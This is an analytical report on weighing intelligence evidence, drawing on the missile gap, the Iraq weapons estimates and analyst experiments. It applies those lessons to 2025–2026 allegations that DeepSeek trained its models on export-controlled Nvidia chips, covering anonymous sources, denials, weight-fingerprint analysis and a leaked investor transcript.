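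When the two grades conflicted, the captains gave more weight to the information grade. They gave an average probability of 75% to a report from an unreliable source that other sources had confirmed (E1). That is reasonable if the confirmation is real. But if the other sources had merely heard the story from the same person, anyone who used the report later could not tell from the grade of 1 that it lacked independent confirmation.

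In a later experiment with 74 Canadian and British analysts, the wording of the question changed the result. When asked how accurate a report was likely to be, the analysts rated E1 above A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 above E1. In a second experiment, 175 members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings showed no clear difference.

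Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such rating methods mask the analyst's subjective judgement when they should guide it. They would replace the all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Samet had proposed a simpler rating, a single probability that the report is true, which would take the source's record into account. This number would be as subjective as a letter grade, but it would let two people see when they disagreed.

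### Tests of competing hypotheses

Heuer's method for comparing explanations in a matrix has done no better in experiments. For *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel recruited 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers picked 25 at random, and the organisation's trainers spent half a day teaching them the method. The other 25 worked however they liked.

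Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts also had twelve pieces of evidence, such as the man's language, and figures for how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, the best answer was the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%, followed by the largest tribe at 31%.

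| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separates the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

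(The totals differ because some untrained analysts left too little written work to assess.)

Training made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Neither group did much better than chance, which would have produced about six right answers in 25. The trained analysts also largely ignored the base rates, in this case the population shares, and the method has no step for using them. Someone who filled in such a matrix for a story about smuggled chips could likewise forget to ask how common smuggling is among comparable companies.

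Only five of the trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Most added up the evidence for and against. The experiment therefore tested the method as people use it after half a day's training, and Heuer's supporters could say the method itself has not been tested fairly. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

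Another objection is that the task named all four hypotheses in advance, so it could not test whether the method helps analysts think of explanations they had overlooked, which may be its best use. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and that they see no reason why a technique that doesn't help with a tidy problem should help with a hard one. This reply is convincing about weighing evidence but does not cover the search for new hypotheses.

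Other results point the same way, though there are fewer independent results than publications. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the probabilities that trained and untrained analysts gave and found the trained ones less coherent and marginally less accurate. But these were the same analysts in the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) reports a separate test, which also found no support for the claim that the method improves probability judgements. The best result in the method's favour is from 2008, when Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that it reduced the influence of a first guess among novices, though not among people with experience of analysis.

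Critics add that scoring evidence one row at a time discourages analysts from asking whether two rows share an origin. A matrix can reveal a shared origin, as the one for DeepSeek's V4 did, but only to someone already looking for it.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a supposed lead that politicians called the missile gap. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that official estimates contributed to the scare but blames it mainly on the run of Soviet successes, which impressed estimators, politicians and the public. Because the estimators and the public were reacting to the same events, their agreement did little to confirm the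 belief.

The forecasts for the middle of 1961 fell as that date approached:

| Source and date | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence chief, November 1959 | 250, of which 185 on launchers |
| National estimate, 1959 | 140–200 on launchers |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later historical accounts | about 4 launchers |

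The Air Force figure is from the military history site Weapons and Warfare, which also gives the intelligence chief's forecast for mid-1963: 800 missiles.

Part of the confusion was over what to count. A missile cannot be fired without a launcher, but according to a CIA history (1975), analysts did not begin to treat the number of launchers as more important than the total number of missiles until late 1959. Counts of accelerators raise a similar problem, because a company may own chips it has not yet installed.

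Evidence against the high forecasts appeared early. In April 1960 a working group from the armed services and intelligence agencies concluded that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. But American spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it stopped that May when the Soviets shot one down. The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August.

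The Soviet R-7 missile needed a large launch complex that would be easy to see in a clear satellite photograph. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric had firmly believed in the missile gap, but they found no such launchers when they examined Corona photographs in January 1961. A photograph without launchers was strong evidence about the area it covered but no evidence about areas under cloud or outside the satellite's path, so confidence had to grow with coverage.

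The national estimate of June 1961 still reflected the earlier view of Soviet missile strength. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay in revising it partly to how badly the new material clashed with expectations. The CIA also did not yet know how far to trust Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was passing it documents about trouble in the missile programme. Bayes' rule allows a strong prior belief to survive some contrary evidence, but this belief was mostly a projection of what the Soviets could build, and nobody had seen the missiles.

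More satellite missions that summer settled the matter. In September the estimators made a "sharp downward revision", according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The same new information strongly supported their earlier estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, so a reader who had discounted all their alarming figures would have been wrong about the missiles aimed at Europe.

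Each service's figures also matched its interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts. The contents page of the June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) lists separate positions for the State Department, the Army and the Navy. The Army and Navy thought the Soviets had no more than a few launchers, and they were right. But they competed with the Air Force for the same budget, so they had a reason to prefer a low number whatever the truth was. A reader who knew what each service wanted could have told which way its figure might be wrong, but not by how much.

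### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, outsiders made the opposite mistake about Iraq. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it regularly. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that in such inspections, governments declared their nuclear material and its locations, and inspectors checked those declarations by measuring the material and watching the sites. The agency depended largely on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

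Iraq's declared material was in order, but elsewhere Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, which separate isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people thought to look for them. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in January 1991, according to the US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers found more than twenty such sites.

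The earlier inspections could have detected the diversion of declared material but had almost no chance of detecting a separate secret programme, so their clean results should barely have changed the odds that one existed. The same applies to a developer's account of one cluster. Auditors could confirm all 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported for V3 and still learn nothing about chips in other buildings.

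Iraq came close to a weapon despite the inspections. Baker writes that this led governments to strengthen the system greatly, giving inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. He counts no known major failures of the strongest version, but his count would not include a violation that nobody has discovered.

### Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002 and 2003

American analysts remembered how much they had missed, and a decade later they overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman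 reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The commission traced the judgement on biological weapons almost entirely to Curveball, the defector with the elaborate story about mobile factories. He was living in Germany, and German intelligence passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out nearly 100 reports based on them. An analyst who searched the files would have found many reports, all from this one man. The Americans could not cross-examine him, and no CIA officer questioned him before the war.

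A defector brought forward by an Iraqi exile group gave an account of mobile laboratories that appeared to support Curveball's. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this defector was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and the October estimate used it. Both accounts came from people with something to gain. Curveball was seeking asylum in Germany, and the exile group wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

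Curveball had described lorries driving in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. According to the commission, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. That was possible, but the wall should still have made them slightly less confident in his account.

The evidence on chemical weapons included satellite images that seemed to show suspicious activity increasing at certain sites. The commission found that the apparent increase may have reflected only more frequent photography of those sites. Reports about a secretive company can multiply in the same way once journalists start paying attention to it, even if the company has not changed what it is doing.

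The dispute about nuclear weapons was over aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use, and they turned out to be for artillery rockets. As with merger rumours, specialist knowledge was a good predictor of who would be right.

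Iraq's past behaviour made all of this easier to believe. The commission concluded that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by wanting evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Iraq could hardly supply it, because it had secretly destroyed most of its stocks in 1991 without keeping full records. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and made several hundred visits without finding any stockpiles. Their searches were much better than those before 1991 because they could go to undeclared sites, but the results persuaded few people in Washington.

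The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it described an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. Because its remit did not cover how politicians then used the intelligence, its findings explain why the estimate was wrong better than they explain why the public heard so little of the disagreement behind it.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

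These three weapons cases cannot show how often such estimates are wrong, because historians remember them for the size of their errors. They are more useful as a guide to what to check in a story about chips: whether the sources saw the servers firsthand, which number each source would like to be true, and whether anyone is treating a search that found nothing as proof of concealment.

The 33% base rate for merger rumours is a poor guide to the accuracy of chip stories, because the two differ in ways whose effects nobody has measured. A merger rumour is partly a prediction, and talks can fail after a reporter has described them correctly. A claim that a developer has certain chips is true or false on the day it appears, so chip stories might be right more often. But a merger reporter knows that events will soon expose a mistake, since a bid has to be public, while a reporter who writes about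 smuggled servers may never face such a test. That might make chip stories less accurate.

Chips are harder to find than early missiles, because the Soviet R-7 had to stand on a huge launch pad, while a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's. Finding Nvidia chips at a Chinese developer also would not prove a legal violation, whereas finding a single biological weapon in Iraq would have, because Iraq had no right to any.

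Outsiders will probably never search DeepSeek's data centres as the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq. But DeepSeek publishes its models and technical papers, which outsiders can examine for traces of the hardware used to develop them, whereas American analysts in 1960 had no Soviet missile to examine.

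## Unnamed sources, official allegations and denials about DeepSeek's chips

Until late 2026, most of what outsiders believed about DeepSeek's chips came from what people had said. In January 2025, well-known figures in the AI industry repeated the claim that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. From December 2025, unnamed sources alleged that it was training its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Both claims grew stronger as people repeated them, at first without any new evidence to justify the change.

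### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

DeepSeek's account of V3 struck many people as too good to be true. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025) compares the 2,048 chips and 2.8 million hours of chip time that DeepSeek reported with the 49,152 H100s and 39.3 million hours that Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 models. Anyone who doubted that DeepSeek's methods could be that much better than Meta's had reason to suspect that DeepSeek had chips it hadn't disclosed.

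Alexandr Wang of Scale AI offered that explanation on CNBC. He suspected that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not talk about them because of US export controls. Elon Musk replied to the claim on social media with "Obviously". Sherwood News described most of the suspicion as speculation. It noted reports of smugglers taking H100s into China but said there was no evidence that DeepSeek was involved.

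Patel and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, published their own estimate on 31 January. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which they said was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". heise online gives their breakdown by type, and adds 10,000 older A100s, which is why some articles put the total at 60,000. Using the H20's 15% of an H100's speed, the two versions compare as follows:

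| Chip | Wang | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | none mentioned | 10,000 |
| H20 | none mentioned | 30,000 |
| All Hopper chips | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 24,500 |

In Wang's version, DeepSeek has twice the computing power that Patel and colleagues describe and five times as many H100s, the only chips in the table that Nvidia could never send to China without a licence. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 there until late 2023, and the H20 was still on sale when Patel and colleagues wrote. But even the 10,000 H100s in their version came from the grey market, according to heise online.

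heise online suggests that Wang's figure was a misunderstanding, because the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to the Hopper generation. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months, so he may have heard its total and attached the name of the best-known Hopper chip. Nobody has shown that this happened. But two people who estimated a hidden stock independently would seldom both arrive at 50,000, so a shared origin is the likelier explanation.

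Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, repeated the number that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He gave it as a count of Hopper chips and attributed it to others' reports.

None of these people claimed to have seen DeepSeek's servers, and three of them had an interest in the answer. Wang's company sold training data to American AI developers. Musk and Amodei ran competitors of DeepSeek, and Amodei's essay argued for strict export controls. If DeepSeek had secretly used 50,000 H100s, American developers would not have to explain why a Chinese company needed so much less hardware than they did. Patel and colleagues sell research on the chip industry, so striking numbers attract subscribers, but their business also depends on getting those numbers right.

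It is safer to treat the statements available in early 2025 from Wang, Musk, Amodei and SemiAnalysis as one source, the SemiAnalysis estimate, than as four. Musk only expressed agreement, and Amodei said he was passing on a report. The estimate that DeepSeek's servers had cost $1.6 billion doesn't corroborate the chip count either, because SemiAnalysis calculated the cost from that count, according to heise online.

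Later evidence has not settled how many H100s DeepSeek had. In June 2025 a US official alleged "large volumes" of them without giving a number, and a count attributed to DeepSeek's founder became public only through a leaked transcript in 2026. The analysis of model weights that linked V4 to Blackwell cannot distinguish H100s from H800s, because both leave the same traces. Patel and colleagues' figure of 10,000 therefore remains an estimate. Wang's figure of 50,000 is less credible, because the only people who published a breakdown of that total explicitly rejected his claim.

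### Six people and several thousand Blackwells

The second claim began with a December 2025 story in The Information. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), its sources said that Blackwell chips had gone to data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, and that after an inspection someone had dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. DeepSeek was allegedly using the chips to develop its next model.

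Summaries of the story differ on the details. Bloomberg describes the countries as unspecified, while The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* places the data centres in Southeast Asia. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives The Information's figure as about 2,000 chips, fewer than most readers would take "several thousand" to mean.

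A journalist could truthfully cite six people familiar with the matter even if only one had seen the servers and told the other five. Each of the six might also have known only part of the story, with one knowing about the shipments and another about DeepSeek's plans. Readers do not know whether the sources worked for DeepSeek, dealers, server makers or a government, so they cannot tell what each had to gain.

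The Information's reporters presumably knew all this and judged the sources good enough. Their account also described in detail how the chips travelled and what kind of servers held them. In merger rumours, such detail was a modest sign that the reporter had good access.

### The official who spoke to Reuters

On 23 February 2026 a senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China. The official also said that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from the model, and that the model had probably learned from the outputs of American models.

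The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The story does not say how many chips there were, when they arrived, or whether the official had seen the underlying intelligence or only a summary. It also got the timing wrong, since it said the model was expected as soon as the following week and DeepSeek released V4 two months later.

The official's account might share an origin with The Information's. Some of The Information's six sources could have been American officials with access to the same intelligence. The government could also have started looking into DeepSeek because of the article, or the official could have found the article convincing. But the location and the plan to remove signs do not appear in summaries of The Information's story. Someone only repeating that story would have had to get these details elsewhere or invent them.

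The new details make the official's statement stronger evidence than a plain repeat. But nobody outside the government has confirmed them, and the official spoke during a debate in Washington over whether to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. An opponent of those sales would have had a reason to publicise the claim, but so would an official who simply thought the public should know. In the worked example, a second newspaper's repeat of the first story had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a fully independent report would have had 3. A ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for the official's statement.

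Reuters soon described the claim in stronger terms. In an early version of its story, which Deccan Herald published, it called the official's statement news "not previously reported". In the fuller version, it acknowledged The Information's earlier article and described the statement as US government "confirmation" that DeepSeek had the chips. Confirmation normally means that someone has checked a claim against other evidence, but the official had declined to describe any.

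The word "smuggled" entered the reporting in a similar way. In the Reuters story, the official stressed that the United States was not shipping Blackwells to China but declined to say how DeepSeek had obtained them. Saif Khan, the former White House official, used the phrase "smuggled Blackwells" in the same story. After V4 came out in April, Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that US officials had asserted that DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Blackwells. Reuters had also quoted McGuire in its February story. Officials may have told him more since then, but a reader who treats his article as a separate source is probably counting the February claim twice.

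### A claim that explains its own lack of evidence

The official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove signs of Blackwell use made the allegation hard to refute. Suppose outsiders examining a model trained on Blackwells would normally have a 60% chance of finding some trace of them. If they found none, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4, and a reader who had given the allegation a 50% chance of being true would lower that to 29%. But if DeepSeek had removed the signs, the chance of finding a trace might be only 5%. The ratio would then be 0.95, and the reader would lower the estimate only to 49%.

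Similarly, Wang had said that DeepSeek could not talk about its H100s, so its usual silence seemed to fit his theory.

The official may still have been acting in good faith. The government may have learned that DeepSeek planned to hide its use of American chips, and a company breaking export controls would have good reason to hide that. The prediction was also specific enough to be partly wrong.

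In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, found numerical patterns in V4's published weights that match Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents these patterns as evidence that DeepSeek had access to the chips. DeepSeek had therefore left at least one sign in place, perhaps because it did not know anyone could read it. The official may have had other signs in mind, such as the chip's name in a technical paper. V4's paper, unlike V3's, does not name the training chips.

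DePue found no such pattern in a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to Kasanmascheff. If the official's prediction is right, DeepSeek may have learned to remove the pattern. But the company could equally have used different chips or software, so the missing pattern is weak evidence of whether it still has Blackwells.

### What the denials deny

A company can respond to an allegation by denying it, by denying any knowledge of it, or by declining to comment. Newspapers often call all three "denials", but they differ in strength as evidence.

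Nvidia responded to The Information's story by denying knowledge of "phantom data centers", sites built to deceive Nvidia and its server makers, then taken apart and rebuilt elsewhere. The company said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of them, that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", and that it pursues every tip. Gizmodo's *Nvidia* mocks this as a very specific denial.

The quoted sentences contain no denial that DeepSeek has Blackwells, and they could be true even if it does. The data centres may have been genuine when Nvidia inspected them and emptied by their owners later, in which case nobody built them to deceive anyone. DeepSeek may also have bought its Blackwells from a dealer who got them some other way. "Far-fetched" is an opinion, which a company can offer whatever the facts are.

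The value of a denial of knowledge depends on how likely the speaker was to know. Nvidia could not routinely see where its chips were after a sale, and The Decoder notes that the company was still developing a feature to locate Blackwells when the story appeared. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone would have tipped Nvidia off about a real scheme, and that the company would then have avoided this wording. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, which would lower a reader's belief that the scheme was real from 50% to 47%.

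In June 2025 Nvidia had gone further, replying to the official who alleged "large volumes" of H100s that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. This was a factual claim, and a listed company takes some risk if it gets one wrong. Nvidia was well placed to know that DeepSeek had H800s, because it had sold that chip in China, but much less able to rule out H100s, which would have arrived through sellers with strong reasons to hide the buyer.

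The word "used" also matters, because DeepSeek could have trained its published models on H800s while keeping H100s for something else. Its own statement in September 2025 that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s fits what Nvidia said, but doesn't rule out that possibility either. A ratio of around 0.8 seems fair for the claim about H100s. The statement provides no evidence about the Blackwell claim, because it concerned an older generation of chips.

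When Reuters asked about the official's claim in February 2026, Nvidia declined to comment. The change from "far-fetched" to silence is weak evidence that the claim was true, because Nvidia had a simpler reason to be careful. Its H200 sales to China depended on the official's administration, and it would have gained little by publicly contradicting him or her.

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the concept of national security too far. This reply objected to American policy but did not address whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. The next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the circumstances, according to *Reuters*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Someone in her position would not normally know what is in a company's data centre.

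Neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department responded to Reuters. The department might have been expected to comment if the government had simply been announcing a violation, but it could also have stayed quiet to protect an investigation.

| Reply to the Blackwell claim | Kind of reply | Rough likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, December 2025: no substantiation or tips | Denial of knowledge | 0.9 |
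| Nvidia, December 2025: "far-fetched" | Opinion | 1 |
| Nvidia, February 2026: no comment | Refusal | 1 |
| Chinese embassy: criticism of US policy | Reply to a different question | 1 |
| Foreign ministry: not aware | Denial of knowledge | 1 |
| DeepSeek: no response | Silence | 1 |

These ratios are guesses, but much lower ones would be hard to defend. Someone who thought the Blackwell claim likely before reading the replies should still think so afterwards. DeepSeek's usual silence shouldn't make anyone more confident either.

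A denial from DeepSeek would have deserved more weight if the company had named the chips that trained V4, given the cluster's location and let an outside auditor inspect it, because a false account would then have been risky. Nobody reports that DeepSeek offered such details or access. The Vanguard reports that the companies in DePue's analysis had not commented on the analysis.

### Nvidia's record on similar questions

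Nvidia has been similarly sceptical of other smuggling stories, including some where prosecutors had already brought charges. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said that the size and complexity of data centres made smuggling "extremely difficult and risky". If Nvidia gives this kind of answer whether or not there is a court case, its answer doesn't help readers decide which stories are true.

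Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought large numbers of its chips, show that Nvidia may know little about what happens to chips after it sells them. In December 2025 Nvidia said that an internal review had found no evidence that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia also says that it stopped selling to the firm in 2025. Yet Megaspeed went on to import $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Nvidia's claim that it stopped selling and the report of later imports can both be true if Megaspeed bought the chips from other sellers.

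A later case also casts doubt on Nvidia's judgement of what is far-fetched. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send restricted chips to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports an allegation that they used dummy servers to mislead inspectors. The charges are unproven and have no known connection to DeepSeek, but prosecutors evidently found deception on this scale believable.

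Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once said that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle, but their size did not keep at least one out of China. In November 2026, Bloomberg journalists found filings by Chinese firms that had used Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre as security for loans. The equipment included a GB300 rack, a type of cabinet that can weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The journalists checked the rack's serial number in a public warranty database. It is not clear how the rack reached China, and nothing links it to DeepSeek.

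Nvidia's statements about what it had seen may all have been accurate, but they are poor evidence of where chips are because Nvidia often has no way of finding out.

### The case for believing the Blackwell claim

Two sets of unnamed people named the chip before DeepSeek released the model, and evidence from the model later supported them. For V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, DePue tested 469 rows of numbers that seemed unchanged since before training began. An Nvidia Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of them exactly, whereas V4-Flash's numbers did not match an older H100, Kasanmascheff reports. DePue also ruled out specially configured AMD chips, the only other hardware he knew could produce the same pattern. He considers AMD very unlikely for V4-Pro, the larger version, but has not excluded it.

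DePue's test could have given a different result. It matched the newest models he could read from five other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, to Hopper chips. It also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used.

Officials also appear to have been right about another company. In July 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged under his own name that the Chinese developer Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. DePue later matched Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the GB200 or GB300. Two cases are too few to show how often such allegations are right, but they suggest that the government's information about Blackwell chips was better than rumour.

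DeepSeek also had a motive to use Blackwells and a possible supply of them. The Decoder reports that the chips have hardware to speed up sparse attention, in which a model consults only part of the earlier text for each new word. DeepSeek uses this technique to cut running costs. The Decoder also mentions earlier reports that the company had struggled with Huawei's chips. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. A few thousand Blackwells would add very little to that total.

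Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500, which is close to what The Information reported. This agreement only weakly supports the report, because the estimates assume that the same chips did the whole training run, and their margins of error are wide, from 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro.

### The case for doubt

The allegation is that DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4, that the chips were in China, and that smugglers had brought them there. DePue's finding strongly supports the first claim but doesn't address the other two because, as Fernholz points out, DeepSeek could have legally used Blackwells in a foreign data centre.

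Even the first part is not quite proven. The patterns show which chip was used to set a model's starting values, but a developer could then train the model on other hardware, though that would be odd for a run lasting weeks. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have reproduced the result, but he did not name them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. In mid-November, the public code did not yet include the data for V4-Pro, so the evidence outsiders could inspect was better for V4-Flash.

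The Information's sources described servers with eight chips each, according to The Decoder. That fits the finding for V4-Flash, which matches the B200 and B300, but not for V4-Pro, which matches the GB200 or GB300, chips that often come in racks of 72. Either the six sources knew about only part of DeepSeek's supply, or V4-Pro began on chips somewhere else, perhaps rented ones.

The evidence for smuggling in particular is still mostly claims from unnamed people. Nobody has published a serial number, an invoice or a photograph that connects DeepSeek to a smuggled Blackwell. The Shanghai filings show what such evidence can look like.

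The smuggling claim is therefore much more convincing to someone who thinks renting was rare. Suppose DeepSeek certainly used Blackwells, either smuggled or rented. The Information's story might have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of smuggling, and the official's statement, which placed the chips in China, a ratio of 1.5. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the probability of smuggling at 82%. Someone who initially thought renting three times as likely, because it was lawful and easier, would put it at 60%. With more sceptical ratios of 2 and 1.2, the results would be 71% and 44%.

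The calculation leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek did both. In that case the six people, the official and anyone who saw DeepSeek use a foreign data centre could all be right.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

American authorities have become much more active against chip smuggling. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments said they had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. They also announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but no charges against it. Press coverage up to early December mentions no charge or penalty against DeepSeek over the Blackwells.

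The lack of public action against DeepSeek should reduce belief in the smuggling claim only slightly. American prosecutors cannot easily arrest anyone at a company in Hangzhou, and a public case might reveal how the government got its information. If there was a 10% chance that a true claim would have led to public action by now, the lack of action has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Such cases are slow even when the company is easier to reach. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected its site in Singapore in June 2025, and more than a year later prosecutors had still announced no charges.

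## The leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting

In late July 2026, a transcript spread on Chinese social media that seemed to give Liang Wenfeng's own account of DeepSeek's chips. It covered an online meeting on 20 May, at which the founder talked to investors for nearly four hours about prices, research, Huawei, chip design and the difficulty of buying accelerators. If the transcript is genuine, it is the only known statement of DeepSeek's total chip stock by someone who was sure to know it.

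*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript and that Bloomberg did not verify it. Even if Liang made these remarks, the transcript may have his numbers wrong, and he may not have been telling the truth.

### How the text got out

There is good evidence that the meeting took place. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026) described it on 18 June, five weeks before the leak. DeepSeek held the meeting on Tencent's video-conferencing system in mid-May, after choosing most of the investors, and gave each institution two places. Ten institutions eventually invested, so if only they attended, the audience was about twenty people. Partway through, the host asked attendees not to pass on the numbers or record the screen, according to kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post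 based on the full Chinese text.

Someone recorded the meeting anyway and has not been publicly identified. The transcript circulated on WeChat for about a day before the original post disappeared. Tencent's technology news outlet published an edited version that sorted Liang's remarks into 118 items. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated selected questions and answers and noted that the text was more sensitive in some areas. Zhang reported on 23 July, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, that the business news outlet Yicai had seen what it called the minutes.

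These versions all seem to come from one recording, so if three of them give the same number of chips, that shows only that they copied it correctly. Tencent's version might deserve a little more weight, because Tencent invested in DeepSeek and probably had people in the meeting who could have spotted a forgery, though its journalists may never have asked them.

DeepSeek seems unlikely to have leaked the text itself. A company staging a leak would have cut the remark about buying "noncompliant" chips, and it would not have wanted to disrupt its own fundraising. The blog's author still wonders whether it did, since the coverage was mostly flattering and Liang hardly ever gives interviews.

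### Reasons to think it genuine

Liu's article quotes several of Liang's remarks as people remembered them, including that DeepSeek had no fame and was just a group of very ordinary people. Nearly the same words appear in Wu's English version of the transcript, in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). Two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of making money, which is also a main theme of the transcript.

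Both reports appeared before the leaked text, so neither can be based on it. A forger could have used them, but would still have had to invent the rest of a four-hour conversation with investors and keep it coherent.

The transcript also contains the kind of mistake that speech-recognition software makes. In The Low Down's translation, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up with the "MILES/office level". The newsletter explains "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training framework, but it makes little sense for a coding agent to catch up with that. "Office" is more likely a mishearing of Opus, an Anthropic model. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) compared an English transcription of the audio with the Chinese text and also found that the software had garbled the names of competitors' models. Someone typing a fake would be less likely to make such errors, though a careful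 forger could add them.

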